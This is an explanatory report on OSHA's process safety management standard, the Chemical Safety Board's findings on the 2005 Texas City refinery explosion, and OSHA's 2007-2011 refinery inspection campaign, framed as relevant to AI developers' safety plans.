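# Enforcing process safety rules at refineries: OSHA's inspection campaign, the Chemical Safety Board's findings, and what they imply for AI safety plans

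## What do process safety rules require, and who enforces them?

Process safety is the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases at plants that handle dangerous chemicals in bulk. The main US rules date from the 1990s. They require each company to write its own safety program, follow it and keep records, but they don't specify details such as how an oil refinery should start up a distillation tower. Government inspectors check the plant against the company's program and against published engineering codes. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that writes and enforces workplace safety rules, has regulated refineries this way since 1992. An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, in 2005 and a fire at a refinery in Richmond, California, in 2012 raised doubts about how well this approach works. Some recent laws hold AI developers to safety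 plans that the developers write themselves, so the refinery record is also relevant outside the chemical industry.

### Injuries and catastrophes

People get hurt at refineries in two ways. Most injuries are slips, trips, falls, burns and cuts, which *Impact of BP Baker Report* (Rodriguez, 2011) groups under personal safety. These accidents happen often and usually hurt one person at a time. A process accident begins when a flammable or toxic substance escapes from the pipes and vessels that hold it. A refinery may go decades without a large process accident and then have one that kills fifteen people in an afternoon, as happened at Texas City.

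The difference matters for enforcement because OSHA long used injury rates to decide where to send inspectors. *Industry Accident History*, a chapter of OSHA's report on a 1989 chemical plant explosion, lists 2.6 lost-workday injuries per 100 full-time workers in oil refining for 1988, about half the manufacturing average of 5.3. OSHA targeted most of its planned safety inspections in manufacturing by comparing industries with that average, so refineries looked like a low priority. Yet the same chapter reproduces an insurance review of the 150 costliest accidents in the oil and chemical industries from 1959 to 1988, in which refineries account for 40 percent of the losses, more than any other kind of plant.

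A low injury rate is weak evidence that a refinery will avoid a major accident, because the rate consists almost entirely of falls and cuts. A corroding pipe or a broken alarm adds nothing to it unless it contributes to an accident that injures someone. The Texas City refinery's recordable injury rate was one-third of the industry average before the explosion there, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), a report by the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), an independent federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

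*Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2007) found only weak evidence that chemical plants with fewer injuries also had fewer major accidents. The researchers matched the injury records of 1,086 facilities with the accidents those facilities reported to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for 1996 to 2000, and allowed for the quantity and danger of the chemicals on each site. Most of the accidents were far smaller than Texas City, so the study cannot settle what predicts the worst events, but it gives a regulator little reason to choose inspection targets by injury rate.

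### How the two rules came about

In 1984 a toxic release at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed several thousand people. OSHA carried out 40 special inspections of American chemical plants over the next two years. It concluded that its usual method of checking a workplace against safety standards one by one would not find hazards of this kind, and that inspectors needed to examine how a company managed its plant as well as the physical conditions. In 1989 an explosion at the Phillips 66 petrochemical plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people and injured 130. OSHA was already doing preliminary work on a new standard, and in the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 Congress ordered both OSHA and EPA to issue rules to prevent catastrophic chemical accidents.

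OSHA published *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), usually called the PSM standard, in February 1992, and it took effect that May. EPA followed in 1996 with its Risk Management Program (RMP) rule, which *Accident Epidemiology and the U.S. Chemical Industry* (Kleindorfer, Belke and colleagues, 2003) also traces to Bhopal.

### What the PSM standard contains

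OSHA's process safety management standard applies to any process that holds the threshold quantity of a listed chemical (1,500 pounds for chlorine, 1,000 for hydrogen fluoride), and to most processes with 10,000 pounds or more of flammable gas or highly flammable liquid. Fourteen paragraphs, (c) to (p), set out its duties. The current text is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, under *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*.

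| Paragraph | Element | What the employer must do |
|---|---|---|
| (c) | Employee participation | Consult workers on the program and give them access to the hazard analyses |
| (d) | Process safety information | Compile written data on the chemicals, the technology and the equipment |
| (e) | Process hazard analysis | Have a team work out what could go wrong, and update the analysis at least every five years |
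| (f) | Operating procedures | Write instructions for each phase of operation and certify every year that they are current |
| (g) | Training | Train operators, with a refresher at least every three years |
| (h) | Contractors | Evaluate contractors' safety records and tell them about the hazards |
| (i) | Pre-startup safety review | Confirm that a new or significantly modified facility is ready before chemicals go in |
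| (j) | Mechanical integrity | Inspect, test and repair critical equipment |
| (k) | Hot work permit | Issue a permit for welding and similar work on or near the process |
| (l) | Management of change | Review the safety effects of a change before making it |
| (m) | Incident investigation | Begin investigating within 48 hours any event that caused, or could have caused, a catastrophic release |
| (n) | Emergency planning and response | Keep an emergency action plan for the entire plant |
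| (o) | Compliance audits | Evaluate its own compliance at least every three years and document the corrections |
| (p) | Trade secrets | Give the people who do this work the information they need, even if it is secret |

Five of these elements drew the most citations in OSHA's later national campaign of refinery inspections, according to the agency's *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2017).

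The other process safety requirements rely on process safety information. For example, a relief valve opens to release pressure before a vessel bursts. The refinery must have a written record of how its engineers designed the relief system and why, and must document that the equipment meets "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices" (RAGAGEP). These practices are set out in published codes and industry standards, such as the American Petroleum Institute's guide to sizing relief valves. The company may choose which to apply, and an internal company standard can count.

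A process hazard analysis is a structured review by a team that includes engineers and at least one person with experience of the process. The team identifies what could fail, what would happen next and which safeguards exist. It must also consider human factors, meaning whether people can do what the safeguards require. At some refineries, OSHA found that the analysis had missed emergency valves placed where an operator sent to close them would be in danger. The employer must promptly resolve each of the team's recommendations and record how, though OSHA accepts a documented finding that no real hazard exists as a resolution.

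Operating procedures must cover startup, normal running, temporary operations and every kind of shutdown. For a distillation tower, where a refinery separates oil by boiling point, they must state the safe limits for conditions such as temperature and pressure, the consequences of going outside them and the steps for bringing the tower back within them.

Mechanical integrity rules cover pressure vessels, piping, relief devices, shutdown systems, alarms and pumps. If a refinery's own inspector finds that corrosion has thinned a pipe wall below its acceptable limit, the company must record the date, the inspector's name, the piece of equipment and the result. It must then either repair the pipe before using it again, or take measures to keep operation safe and repair it in a timely way.

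The management of change rule applies when a refinery changes its chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures. Replacing a worn valve with one that meets the same design specification needs no review, because the standard exempts a "replacement in kind". If the new valve is made of a different material, the refinery must first set out the technical basis for the change and its effect on safety. The rule does not cover mergers or cuts to budgets or staff. The CSB considered this a serious omission and in 2007 recommended that OSHA extend the rule to organizational changes.

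The standard does not require companies to send these documents to OSHA or to wait for approval before operating. Companies keep them at the plant, and OSHA sees them when it inspects.

### Three kinds of rule

Much of the later argument about enforcement depends on how a rule is written. A prescriptive rule states the specific measure an employer must take. OSHA's *Instance-by-Instance Citation Policy for Serious, Repeat, and Other-Than-Serious Violations* (2024) quotes an example from construction that requires employers to fully plank or deck scaffold platforms on all working levels, which an inspector can check by looking at the platforms.

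OSHA describes the PSM standard as performance-based, meaning that it sets goals and leaves the method to the company. For example, a hazard analysis must be "appropriate to the complexity of the process." An inspector cannot use a checklist to decide whether the analysis of a particular unit was good enough. The advantage of this approach is that one standard can cover refineries, chlorine plants and processes that did not exist when it was issued in 1992.

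A company satisfies an activity-based rule by completing a task, whether or not the task reduces risk. The annual certification of operating procedures comes close to being such a rule. A signed form is easy to produce and check, but it protects nobody if the person signing has not compared the procedure with what operators actually do. At Texas City, staff had checked off an outdated startup procedure as current. So the PSM standard is a performance-based rule that contains some activity-based duties, which are easier to inspect than the rest.

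### Who does what

EPA's RMP rule protects the public around a plant, while OSHA protects the workers inside it. The rule covers 140 substances, 77 of them toxic and 63 flammable. A plant that holds more than the threshold quantity of any of them must file a risk management plan with EPA and update it at least every five years. The plan describes the hazards, a worst-case release, the accidents of the previous five years, and the programs for prevention and emergency response. The Texas City refinery's worst case was a release of hydrogen fluoride that could travel 25 miles, an area with 550,000 residents. The rule sorts processes into three program levels by the danger they pose off site. Refineries like Texas City fall under Program 3, the strictest, whose prevention requirements closely resemble those of OSHA's PSM standard. However, the PSM standard doesn't require refineries to file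 a plan with OSHA.

The CSB's *Business Case for Safety* (2017) describes the board as an "independent, non-regulatory safety agency". It investigates catastrophic accidents and recommends ways to prevent more of them, but it has no rules to enforce and cannot fine a company that ignores a recommendation. Its recommendations can still influence companies. BP set up an outside panel on its safety culture in response to one from August 2005, as the board's chair recalled in *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt*. Other agencies can also be slow to help the CSB. When the board asked OSHA how many process safety inspectors it had and how it trained them, OSHA had not supplied the information by the time the Texas City report came out.

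Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, a state may run its own workplace safety program in place of the federal one. Its standards must be "at least as effective" as the federal ones, and it must adopt a comparable standard within six months of a new federal one, according to OSHA's guide *Process Safety Management*. Some states adopt identical standards, as Virginia's safety board did for PSM in June 1992, according to Virginia DOLI's *Program Directive 12249* (2023). California also runs its own program, so state inspectors were responsible for the Richmond refinery, while Texas City came under federal OSHA.

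### Citations and their prices

When OSHA finds a violation, it issues a citation, a written notice that usually comes with a proposed penalty and a date by which the employer must abate (correct) the hazard. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, a separate body, assesses the penalty. The definitions below come from OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*. The maximum penalties at the time of Texas City come from Claims Journal's *OSHA Penalties to Rise Nearly 80% Beginning August 1* (2016), and the current ones from an OSHA memorandum (2026).

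| Kind of violation | Test | Maximum before August 2016 | Maximum in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | An accident could cause death or serious harm, and the employer knew or should have known of the condition | $7,000 | $16,550 |
| Willful | Intentional disregard of the law, or plain indifference to safety | $70,000 | $165,514 |
| Repeat | A substantially similar violation, generally within five years of an earlier final citation | $70,000 | $165,514 |
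| Failure to abate | A hazard that OSHA already cited and the employer never corrected | $7,000 a day | $16,550 a day, generally for no more than 30 days |

OSHA starts calculating the penalty for a serious violation from its gravity, which combines the worst injury inspectors could reasonably expect with its likelihood. The penalty is the full $16,550 if a death is probable and $11,823 if it is improbable, the same as for a probable injury that needs only minor treatment. This scale suits hazards like a missing guardrail much better than those at a refinery, where the hazards that matter most are improbable and deadly, although a local OSHA director can choose the higher figure as a deterrent. OSHA then takes off up to 70 percent for small employers and nothing for those with more than 250 workers. It can also reduce the penalty for a clean history and, in less grave cases, for good faith.

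The maximum fine for a willful citation is ten times that for a serious one, but a willful citation is harder to support. OSHA needs evidence that the employer knew of both the requirement and the violation and did not correct the hazard, or that it was plainly indifferent to its workers' safety. OSHA does not need to show malice. If a willful violation of a standard causes a worker's death, the employer can also be criminally prosecuted, and a first conviction carries up to six months in prison.

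Because each penalty ceiling applies per violation, the size of a fine depends heavily on how OSHA counts violations. It normally combines several breaches of one standard into a single item, but a 1990 policy lets it cite every instance separately in "egregious" willful cases, which is how fines reach the millions. After Texas City it alleged more than 300 such violations. At the $70,000 ceiling, 300 violations come to $21 million, roughly what BP agreed to pay. In 2023 and 2024 OSHA extended per-instance citations to serious and repeat violations, provided that the standard's wording allows it (per machine or per employee, for example) and that no single fix would correct all the instances. OSHA can therefore cite ten unguarded machines as ten violations, but it would cite only one if ten workers were exposed to a fall that a single available guardrail would have prevented.

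The penalty for failure to abate is the only one that grows with time. Thirty days come to $496,500 at the 2026 rate, up from $210,000 before August 2016. The daily penalty cannot start while the employer is contesting the citation, because the duty to correct the hazard is suspended until the case ends. According to Open Casebook's *OSHA Enforcement*, a law school text, 90 percent of cases settle for a reduced fine, often in exchange for a promise to fix the hazard quickly.

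## What did investigators find at Texas City?

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on March 23, 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the CSB, whose report is the main account of the accident. BP had written rules covering most of what went wrong that day, but the investigators found that people at the refinery often did not follow them and that managers had records showing this.

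### How the explosion happened

The accident began in a unit that makes high-octane ingredients for gasoline, where operators were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after a month of maintenance. To start such a tower, operators pump in liquid hydrocarbons, heat them, and draw the heavier liquid off the bottom into storage tanks. The bottom of the tower normally holds about six and a half feet of liquid.

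The tower's level gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom, up to about nine feet. Above that, operators could not readily tell how much liquid the tower held. During the night shift, an operator filled the tower until the gauge read 99 percent, when the actual level was about 13 feet. One high-level alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m. A second, independent alarm failed, and nobody noticed. The operator left no record of which startup steps he had completed.

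The day shift resumed pumping at 9:51 a.m. People had left a morning meeting understanding that the startup would not go ahead, because managers believed the storage tanks were full, but nobody told the crew. The operator at the control board thought he had instructions not to send the heavy liquid to storage, so he closed the outlet valve. Liquid flowed in for about three hours with little or no outflow.

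The instruments made the problem hard to see. Technicians had calibrated the level gauge for a liquid of the wrong density, and its reading fell as the contents warmed. By 1:04 p.m. it showed 7.9 feet, when the liquid was at 158 feet. The glass for checking the level by eye had been too dirty to read for several years. The control system displayed the flow into and out of the unit on separate screens. The one supervisor on shift who knew the unit had left at 10:47 a.m. for a family emergency, and nobody replaced him.

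Shortly before 1 p.m. liquid began to leave the tower through the outlet valve. This hot liquid passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the liquid coming in, so the contents expanded and the level kept rising for a few minutes even as the tower started to drain. At 1:14 liquid spilled over the top into a pipe that ran down the outside to three relief valves, 148 feet below. The weight of liquid in the pipe roughly tripled the pressure at the valves, and they opened.

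Over six minutes the valves released about 52,000 gallons into a blowdown drum, a vessel that catches emergency releases, but the drum and its stack could hold less than half of that. The 1950s system vented to the open air, whereas a modern one would burn the vapor safely in a flare. Some of the liquid drained into a sewer, and about 7,600 gallons shot out of the top of the stack in under two minutes and evaporated as it fell. At 1:20 the vapor cloud exploded. An idling diesel pickup truck 25 feet from the drum probably ignited it.

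BP had placed office trailers as close as 121 feet to the drum. All 15 of the dead were contractors in or near the trailers, and 12 of them were in the same one. None of them needed to be there for the startup.

### The written program and the practice

BP said afterwards that following the startup procedure would have prevented the explosion. This is probably true, because the procedure required operators to run the outlet valve in automatic mode and hold the gauge reading at 50 percent, which should have kept liquid flowing out.

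The CSB examined the computer records of all 19 startups of the tower since April 2000, including the last one. Operators had filled the tower beyond the range of the gauge in 15 of them, and both level and pressure had stayed within limits in only one. The level swung sharply during startups, and if it fell too low, the flow to a furnace could stop and damage the furnace. Operators therefore kept the level high and often worked the outlet valve by hand. The startup procedure did not cover the swings or warn of the danger of overfilling. Managers still certified it every year as up to date, and they let operators mark steps "not applicable" without any review of the risk.

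These records make it hard to blame the explosion on one careless crew. The deviations on March 23 were more extreme than earlier ones but similar in kind, and managers could have looked up the earlier ones at any time in the previous five years.

BP's policy called for a formal safety review before restarting a unit after maintenance. A technical team had to check the alarms, instruments and procedures, and senior managers had to confirm that everyone not needed had left the area. OSHA's standard does not require such a review after ordinary maintenance. The refinery had applied the policy for two years, although the document was still marked "For Comment". Nobody carried out the review for this startup, because the process safety coordinator for the area did not know that the policy applied. A proper review would probably have got people out of the trailers, even if it had missed the faulty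 gauge.

In September 2004 a team filled in a management of change form for the first trailer, a double-wide. The checklist asked whether it would stand within 350 feet of a process unit. The team correctly answered yes, which required it to analyze the danger to the people inside, but none of its members had learned how. Instead, they attached a drawing of the trailer's interior and measured its distance from a warehouse. Contractors moved in that November, although two safety actions were still open and the unit's superintendent never approved the change. BP then put nine more trailers in the same area without any review.

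A proper siting analysis might not have saved the people in the trailers. The CSB compared the actual damage with the predictions of BP's siting workbook and of the industry guideline behind it, and found that both underestimated how badly a given blast would hurt people in a trailer. Placing a trailer inside the 350-foot line also only required an analysis, so BP could still put one there.

Teams completed the unit's process hazard analyses on schedule in 1993, 1998 and 2003, but none identified that an overfilled tower could send liquid into the blowdown drum. The 1998 team did not address a February 1994 accident in which operators overfilled another tower in the unit and its relief valves released a large amount of vapor through the same blowdown stack. A separate review of the relief system considered overfilling but judged it not credible because the tower had a level gauge and an alarm.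 The refinery then left both instruments off its list of critical equipment, and the CSB found no record of any work on the gauge in the five years before the explosion.

The refinery also lacked the relief-system design record that OSHA's standard requires, and nobody had shown that the drum could hold what the valves might release. By 2005, the study that should have provided the record was 13 years overdue, according to the summary the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) published with its report.

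Many smaller records at the refinery were also wrong or incomplete:

| On paper | In practice |
|---|---|
| Startup checklist: all control valves tested and working | The supervisor who signed this had received a report that one valve was stuck |
| Startup checklist: alarms and instruments checked | The supervisor who initialed this had stopped the checks for lack of time |
| Startup checklist: staffing adequate | A trainee initialed this on his supervisor's orders, and the CSB found no sign that anyone had discussed staffing |
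| Maintenance software tracks each repair | Staff could close a work order without doing the work |
| Change review: the unit now has a program of emergency drills | Auditors found no such program |
| Appraisals: 100 percent complete in 2003 and 2004 | Auditors found that 25 percent of the unit's operators got a yearly appraisal |
| Software alerts managers when a unit runs outside its limits | Nobody had activated the alerts, and the limits did not include a high level in the tower |

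The CSB called this a "check the box" mentality, a phrase BP already knew. In late 2004 the refinery had hired the consultancy Telos Group, which surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112. Its January 2005 report warned that staff were at high risk of ticking off safety tasks and then paying no further attention to the danger. BP's process safety audits in 2001 and 2004 had also found weaknesses across the refinery, but no finding mentioned this unit.

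### Budget cuts and bonuses

BP took over the refinery when it merged with Amoco in 1999, and BP's chief executive soon called for cutting cash costs by at least 25 percent across the merged company. Texas City came close to that target within a year. The head of another BP refinery thought the target was unsafe and refused to meet it in full. A 2002 BP study found that maintenance spending at Texas City had already fallen by 41 percent under Amoco between 1992 and 1999, and attributed the equipment's poor condition to that drop.

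Some of the effects are easy to link to the accident. In 1999 the refinery cut the number of control board operators for this unit and a neighboring one from two to one, and it later gave the remaining operator a third unit. By the day of the explosion, the operator had worked 29 consecutive 12-hour shifts. The training department shrank from 28 people to eight between 1998 and 2004. In 2002 engineers designing a flare for the neighboring unit asked whether to make the pipe large enough to serve this one too. The refinery manager chose the smaller pipe, which saved $150,000. The CSB concluded that a flare system would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe.

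However, lack of money does not explain everything. Maintenance spending at Texas City rose by 33 percent in 2003 and 2004, and according to an industry benchmark, it spent more than refineries of similar size and complexity. The CSB replied that a significant part of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. Time pressure more clearly explains why the faulty level gauge was not repaired. Operators had reported it before the startup, but supervisors put off the repair because they thought too little time was left in the maintenance schedule.

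The refinery's bonus plan also encouraged managers to focus on costs and minor injuries. Cost measures counted for 50 percent and safety for 10 percent, and the only safety measure was the recordable injury rate, which was already low. Three workers died at the refinery in 2004, yet managers raised the bonus scores. On March 15, 2005, the site's safety plan listed as a key risk that the refinery would "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Two days later, the refinery's head told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever". The explosion happened on March 23.

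### The Baker Panel and BP's response

At the CSB's urging, BP set up an outside panel, which it also paid for. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) is usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, the former secretary of state James Baker. Its 11 members included a former head of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program. Its job was to examine BP's safety management, safety culture and oversight of its North American refineries, not to determine the causes of the explosion. It covered all five of BP's US refineries: Texas City, Whiting in Indiana, Carson in California, Cherry Point in Washington and Toledo in Ohio.

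The panel's January 2007 report considered overtime, leaks and staff turnover as well as company policy. At Texas City, operators and maintenance workers had averaged 27 percent overtime over four years, leaks had risen from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, and the refinery had had nine managers since 1997. The panel found that all five refineries had "material deficiencies" in process safety and tolerated serious departures from safe practice. According to CBS News, it also concluded that BP had misread its falling injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable. BP paid for the review, so the panel is unlikely to have exaggerated the problems to please its sponsor.

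An accident at Whiting fits the panel's conclusion. In December 2005, nine months after the Texas City explosion, operators at Whiting overfilled a distillation tower during a startup. The outlet valve was closed and a newly installed level gauge had failed. Liquid got into the fuel gas system, and flames shot out of two furnaces, according to the CSB.

The panel made ten recommendations, including an independent monitor who would report to BP's board for five years. It also wanted the board to report publicly on progress, according to Processing Magazine's *BP Acts on Advice of Safety Review Panel*. Reliable Plant reported that BP said it would implement the recommendations on the day the report came out. By then BP had published its own investigation and banned occupied trailers from areas where an explosion could reach them. It had also found that 17 of the 22 blowdown systems at its US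 refineries handled flammable material, and promised to remove all of those that vented to the open air.

### The recommendation that is still open

The CSB thought that existing law was mostly good enough. In *Testimony of Carolyn W. Merritt* (2007), the board's chair told a House subcommittee that following and enforcing the federal rules already in place would probably have prevented the accident. The main gap the board saw in the PSM standard was the lack of any rule on organizational change. It asked OSHA to extend the management of change rule to cover this, but as of 2026 the standard still does not require safety reviews of mergers, reorganizations or budget cuts. That request is reportedly the only one of the investigation's 26 recommendations still open.

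It is unclear how much the extension would have helped at Texas City. BP's own policy already required a review of changes in staffing and organization. The refinery generally ignored this policy for larger decisions such as the budget cuts, and a federal rule would have let OSHA cite it for doing so. But the refinery did review the loss of the second control board operator in 1999, and that review recommended bringing in an extra operator for startups. Another review in 2001 made a similar recommendation. Even so, one operator was running three units during the startup on March 23, 2005.

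## How did OSHA's refinery inspection campaign work, and what did it find?

In June 2007, two years after the Texas City explosion, OSHA's *Petroleum Refinery Process Safety Management National Emphasis Program* (2007) ordered the agency's offices to inspect the process safety program of nearly every refinery under federal jurisdiction. OSHA justified the order by the industry's record. Since its process safety management standard took effect in 1992, the agency had counted 36 fatal or catastrophic chemical releases at refineries, which killed 52 workers and injured 250. The next three industries on its list had 35 such releases combined.

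An emphasis program directs planned inspections at one industry or hazard. Such inspections had been unusual in process safety, where accidents, complaints or referrals had prompted 73 percent of earlier inspections, according to *OSHA's Refinery & Chemical National Emphasis Programs* (Marshall, 2012), an overview by one of the agency's process safety coordinators. Barab (2010), a senior OSHA official, told a Senate subcommittee that the agency chose to cover almost all refineries partly because injury rates could not identify the dangerous ones. He added that contractors did much of the most dangerous work and that their injuries did not appear in the refineries' own rates.

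### From open-ended inspections to lists of questions

OSHA already had a method for checking a process safety program, the Program-Quality-Verification (PQV) inspection. Inspectors broadly reviewed a company's whole program and followed up on whatever seemed deficient. This took so much staff time that OSHA planned only a limited number each year and did very few, according to its *PSM Covered Chemical Facilities National Emphasis Program* (2017), the directive that later absorbed the refinery campaign. Inspecting every refinery this way was not realistic.

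The 2007 directive instead gave inspectors lists of specific questions to answer with yes, no or not applicable. A fixed list, published as an appendix, covered 18 topics, from relief systems to emergency planning. One series of questions dealt with throughput, the amount of material a unit processes. Inspectors first asked whether throughput had changed from the original design rate. If it had, they checked whether the refinery had carried out a management of change review for each change since May 1992, and whether each review gave the technical basis and all the potential safety effects. They then asked whether the review had considered the capacity of the relief system, and whether the team doing the next hazard analysis had considered it too.

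A "no" normally led to a citation, but the inspector first had to check whether the refinery met the requirement in some other way that the company could demonstrate. OSHA also had to establish that the standard applied, that there was a hazard, that the employer knew of it and that workers were exposed to it. The list made a performance-based rule much easier to inspect, but a company could still argue that its own approach was good enough.

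Inspectors also worked from a second list, which changed. Roughly every two to four weeks, OSHA's national enforcement office picked questions from a master list and posted them on an internal website. Inspectors used the version in force on the day the inspection opened. They had to answer every question on it, replacing any that did not apply to the unit with the next one from a backup list. OSHA kept all of these lists secret "for inspection integrity purposes", though it encouraged refineries to read the fixed list and did not mind them preparing for it. A refinery that knew every question in advance could have fixed those items and neglected the rest.

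The directive also required inspectors to put implementation above documentation and "ensure that employers do what they have committed to do". At refineries and large chemical plants, OSHA had typically found "extensive written documentation" of process safety but "inadequate" implementation. The startup procedure at Texas City is a clear example of a written procedure that was poorly implemented.

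The team checked a sample of each refinery's records. It first asked for lists of equipment, procedures and staff, then picked items from them and requested the related records. It drew the training records of four operators and a supervisor at random, and the design records of five relief devices. It chose pressure vessels from among the oldest and those that ran at the highest temperatures and pressures, and read their full histories. Inspectors also interviewed employees and looked at the equipment. OSHA said it started with lists to reduce the amount of paper, but the method also stopped refineries from choosing which files to show.

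### Which units and which refineries

A refinery has many process units, and inspectors did not try to cover them all. After walking around the site, the team leader selected one or more based on the chemicals involved, the accident history, the unit's age, the number of people nearby, any maintenance under way, and the views of lead operators and worker representatives. OSHA did not want teams to spend long on this choice, because one of the most recent major refinery disasters had happened in a unit thought to be among the safer ones. If the refinery had blowdown drums like the one at Texas City, the team had to check at least one, even if it was outside the selected units.

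If the team found a large number of deficiencies, its leader could extend the inspection to other units after consulting the local OSHA director. The directive set no minimum number. Teams also had to inspect the contractors working on or next to the selected unit.

Local offices drew refineries in random order from lists based mainly on the risk management plans that companies file with EPA. A serious accident or a complaint about process safety could move a refinery up the schedule. OSHA planned to do 40 percent of the inspections in the first year and 60 percent in the second, which gave it time to train more inspectors.

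The campaign took about twice as long as planned. In the first year OSHA completed inspections and issued citations at only 14 of the roughly 81 refineries on its list, according to ISHN's *OSHA audit uncovers refinery violations nationwide*. The agency's enforcement director said he had "no intention of ending it after two years" given what inspectors were finding. In August 2009 OSHA reissued the directive, *Petroleum Refinery Process Safety Management National Emphasis Program* (2009), almost unchanged to allow more time in two of its ten regions, one of which included Texas and Louisiana. Inspectors finished in 2011.

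Refineries in OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, which recognize employers with strong safety records, were exempt from the planned inspections, though OSHA could still inspect them after an accident or complaint. Companies qualify for these programs partly by having low injury rates, the measure that OSHA had rejected for choosing which refineries to inspect.

States with their own safety agencies did not have to take part, but most of those with refineries did. OSHA's *Federal Directive Number*, a table of state responses from April 2010, lists Washington State as adopting the campaign in September 2007 and Wyoming as running an alternative. Virginia did not adopt the campaign because the only refinery under its jurisdiction was in the voluntary program.

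### What the inspectors found

The 14 refineries in the first year received 348 citations under the PSM standard, an average of about 25 each, according to OSHA's *Refinery NEP First Year Inspection Results*. Nearly 80 percent fell under five of the standard's elements, and more than half were for violations of 18 requirements.

The pattern barely changed as the campaign went on. The final figures in Marshall's overview add up to 1,017 citations, with 80 percent again under the same five elements:

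| Element | Citations | Share | Examples of what inspectors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical integrity | 198 | 19.5% | Pipe walls thinner than the limit for replacement; broken flange bolts |
| Process safety information | 177 | 17.4% | A relief valve set to open at 540 psi on a vessel rated for 480 |
| Operating procedures | 174 | 17.1% | No procedures for complex blowdown systems; written limits that did not match the control board |
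| Process hazard analysis | 168 | 16.5% | No study of how a release from a blowdown stack could affect control rooms |
| Management of change | 92 | 9.0% | 47 changes to procedures and 58 to alarm settings without a review |
| Incident investigation | 68 | 6.7% | No investigation of pump seal failures or of a fire in a cracking unit |
| Five other elements | 140 | 13.8% | Contractors, audits, training, emergency planning, employee participation |

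The most common violation, with 71 citations, was failing to document that equipment met accepted engineering practice. Another 63 citations were for failing to correct equipment that was outside acceptable limits, and 52 were for failing to address the recommendations of hazard analyses.

Some of the findings closely resembled conditions at Texas City. Inspectors found trailers within reach of an explosion, unreadable level glasses, and relief systems with no design records. Most of the citations about building location, however, concerned permanent structures such as control rooms, according to OSHA's 2017 guide to the campaign's lessons.

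The guide also describes how hazard analyses fell short on human factors. Nearly all teams had covered the subject, but most had missed a specific problem, such as a bypass valve that an operator could reach only by crawling across a pipe rack, or an alarm system that required several mental calculations while an unrealistic number of alarms sounded at once. An inspector who checked only for a section on human factors would not have found these problems.

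Barab was most troubled by the repetition. Inspectors kept finding the same violations at refineries with the same owner, and sometimes in different units of one refinery. OSHA had written to every refinery manager in the country listing the common violations, but was still finding them more than a year later. At the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio, BP had corrected the violations from an earlier inspection, but OSHA reported exactly the same problems in other units. This is a serious weakness for a campaign that usually looked at a small part of each refinery, because a company could fix what the inspectors had cited and leave the same fault in units they had not inspected.

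### Inspections, refineries and penalties

The totals are less certain than the pattern. OSHA said in 2017 that it had inspected every eligible refinery under federal jurisdiction, but did not say how many there were. Marshall reports an average of 11.2 violations and $76,821 in proposed penalties per inspection. If these averages cover the same 1,017 citations, they imply about 90 inspections and $7 million in penalties. That total must exclude the $87 million that OSHA proposed at Texas City in 2009 for hazards BP had failed to correct and for related violations. It may include the $3 million proposed at Toledo, which would be more than two-fifths of it.

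The average of 11.2 violations seems to conflict with the first-year figure of 25 per refinery, probably because OSHA counted the inspection of each contractor separately. By June 2009 it had done 165 inspections under the program, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *ASSE*, about twice the number of refineries on its list. Inspectors found 681 violations, or about four per inspection, but the official who gave the figures put the average at 11.5, probably because he left out inspections that ended without a citation. The average per inspection is therefore a poor measure of how many violations a typical refinery had. Later refineries may also have been in better shape than the first 14. Marshall describes compliance as "highly uneven", which an average does not show.

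The same article put the average penalty for a serious violation at $3,469, about half the $7,000 maximum at the time. Yet the 2007 directive says any violation of the PSM standard could kill or seriously harm workers.

### Reading the counts

Before 2007, process safety inspections led to an average of 2.3 citations and $2,950 in penalties. Per inspection, the campaign found nearly five times as many violations and proposed 26 times as much in penalties. OSHA had predicted in its directive, however, that using lists instead of PQV would mean more inspections with potentially fewer violations in each.

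However, the comparison does not show that lists work better than PQV. The earlier figures combine PQV inspections with every other kind of process safety inspection, including those that followed a single complaint, and they cover smaller plants as well as refineries. Marshall also credits better inspector training and a new focus on engineering codes, and he notes that inspectors using the questions found many violations that were not on the lists. Each of the campaign's inspections took OSHA about 1,000 hours, or roughly 90 hours per violation, compared with 25 hours for an average inspection.

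The share of citations under each element depends partly on which topics OSHA's questions emphasized, according to Marshall. Some elements also contain far more requirements than others, so there are more ways to violate them. The 14 citations for emergency planning might mean that refineries planned well for emergencies, or that inspectors spent little time on the subject.

The selection criteria steered team leaders towards the more dangerous units, so multiplying the violations found in one unit by the number of units would not give a reliable total for a refinery. The choice of refineries is much less of a problem, because OSHA inspected all of them except those in the voluntary program. The results therefore don't come from only a few badly run sites.

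The number of citations also doesn't match the number of hazards. In the directive's example, replacing a valve with one of a different type can affect 11 of the standard's elements, including training, operating procedures and hot work permits, so a refinery that handled the change badly could violate several of them. OSHA told inspectors to consider citing every violation that applied, because each element is supposed to catch what the others miss. For example, a refinery that never inspected a pipe could get one citation for having no inspection procedure and another for not doing the inspection. Inspectors could group related violations, which lowers the count. The count can also understate the problem, since a single citation for inaccurate equipment diagrams might cover errors throughout a unit.

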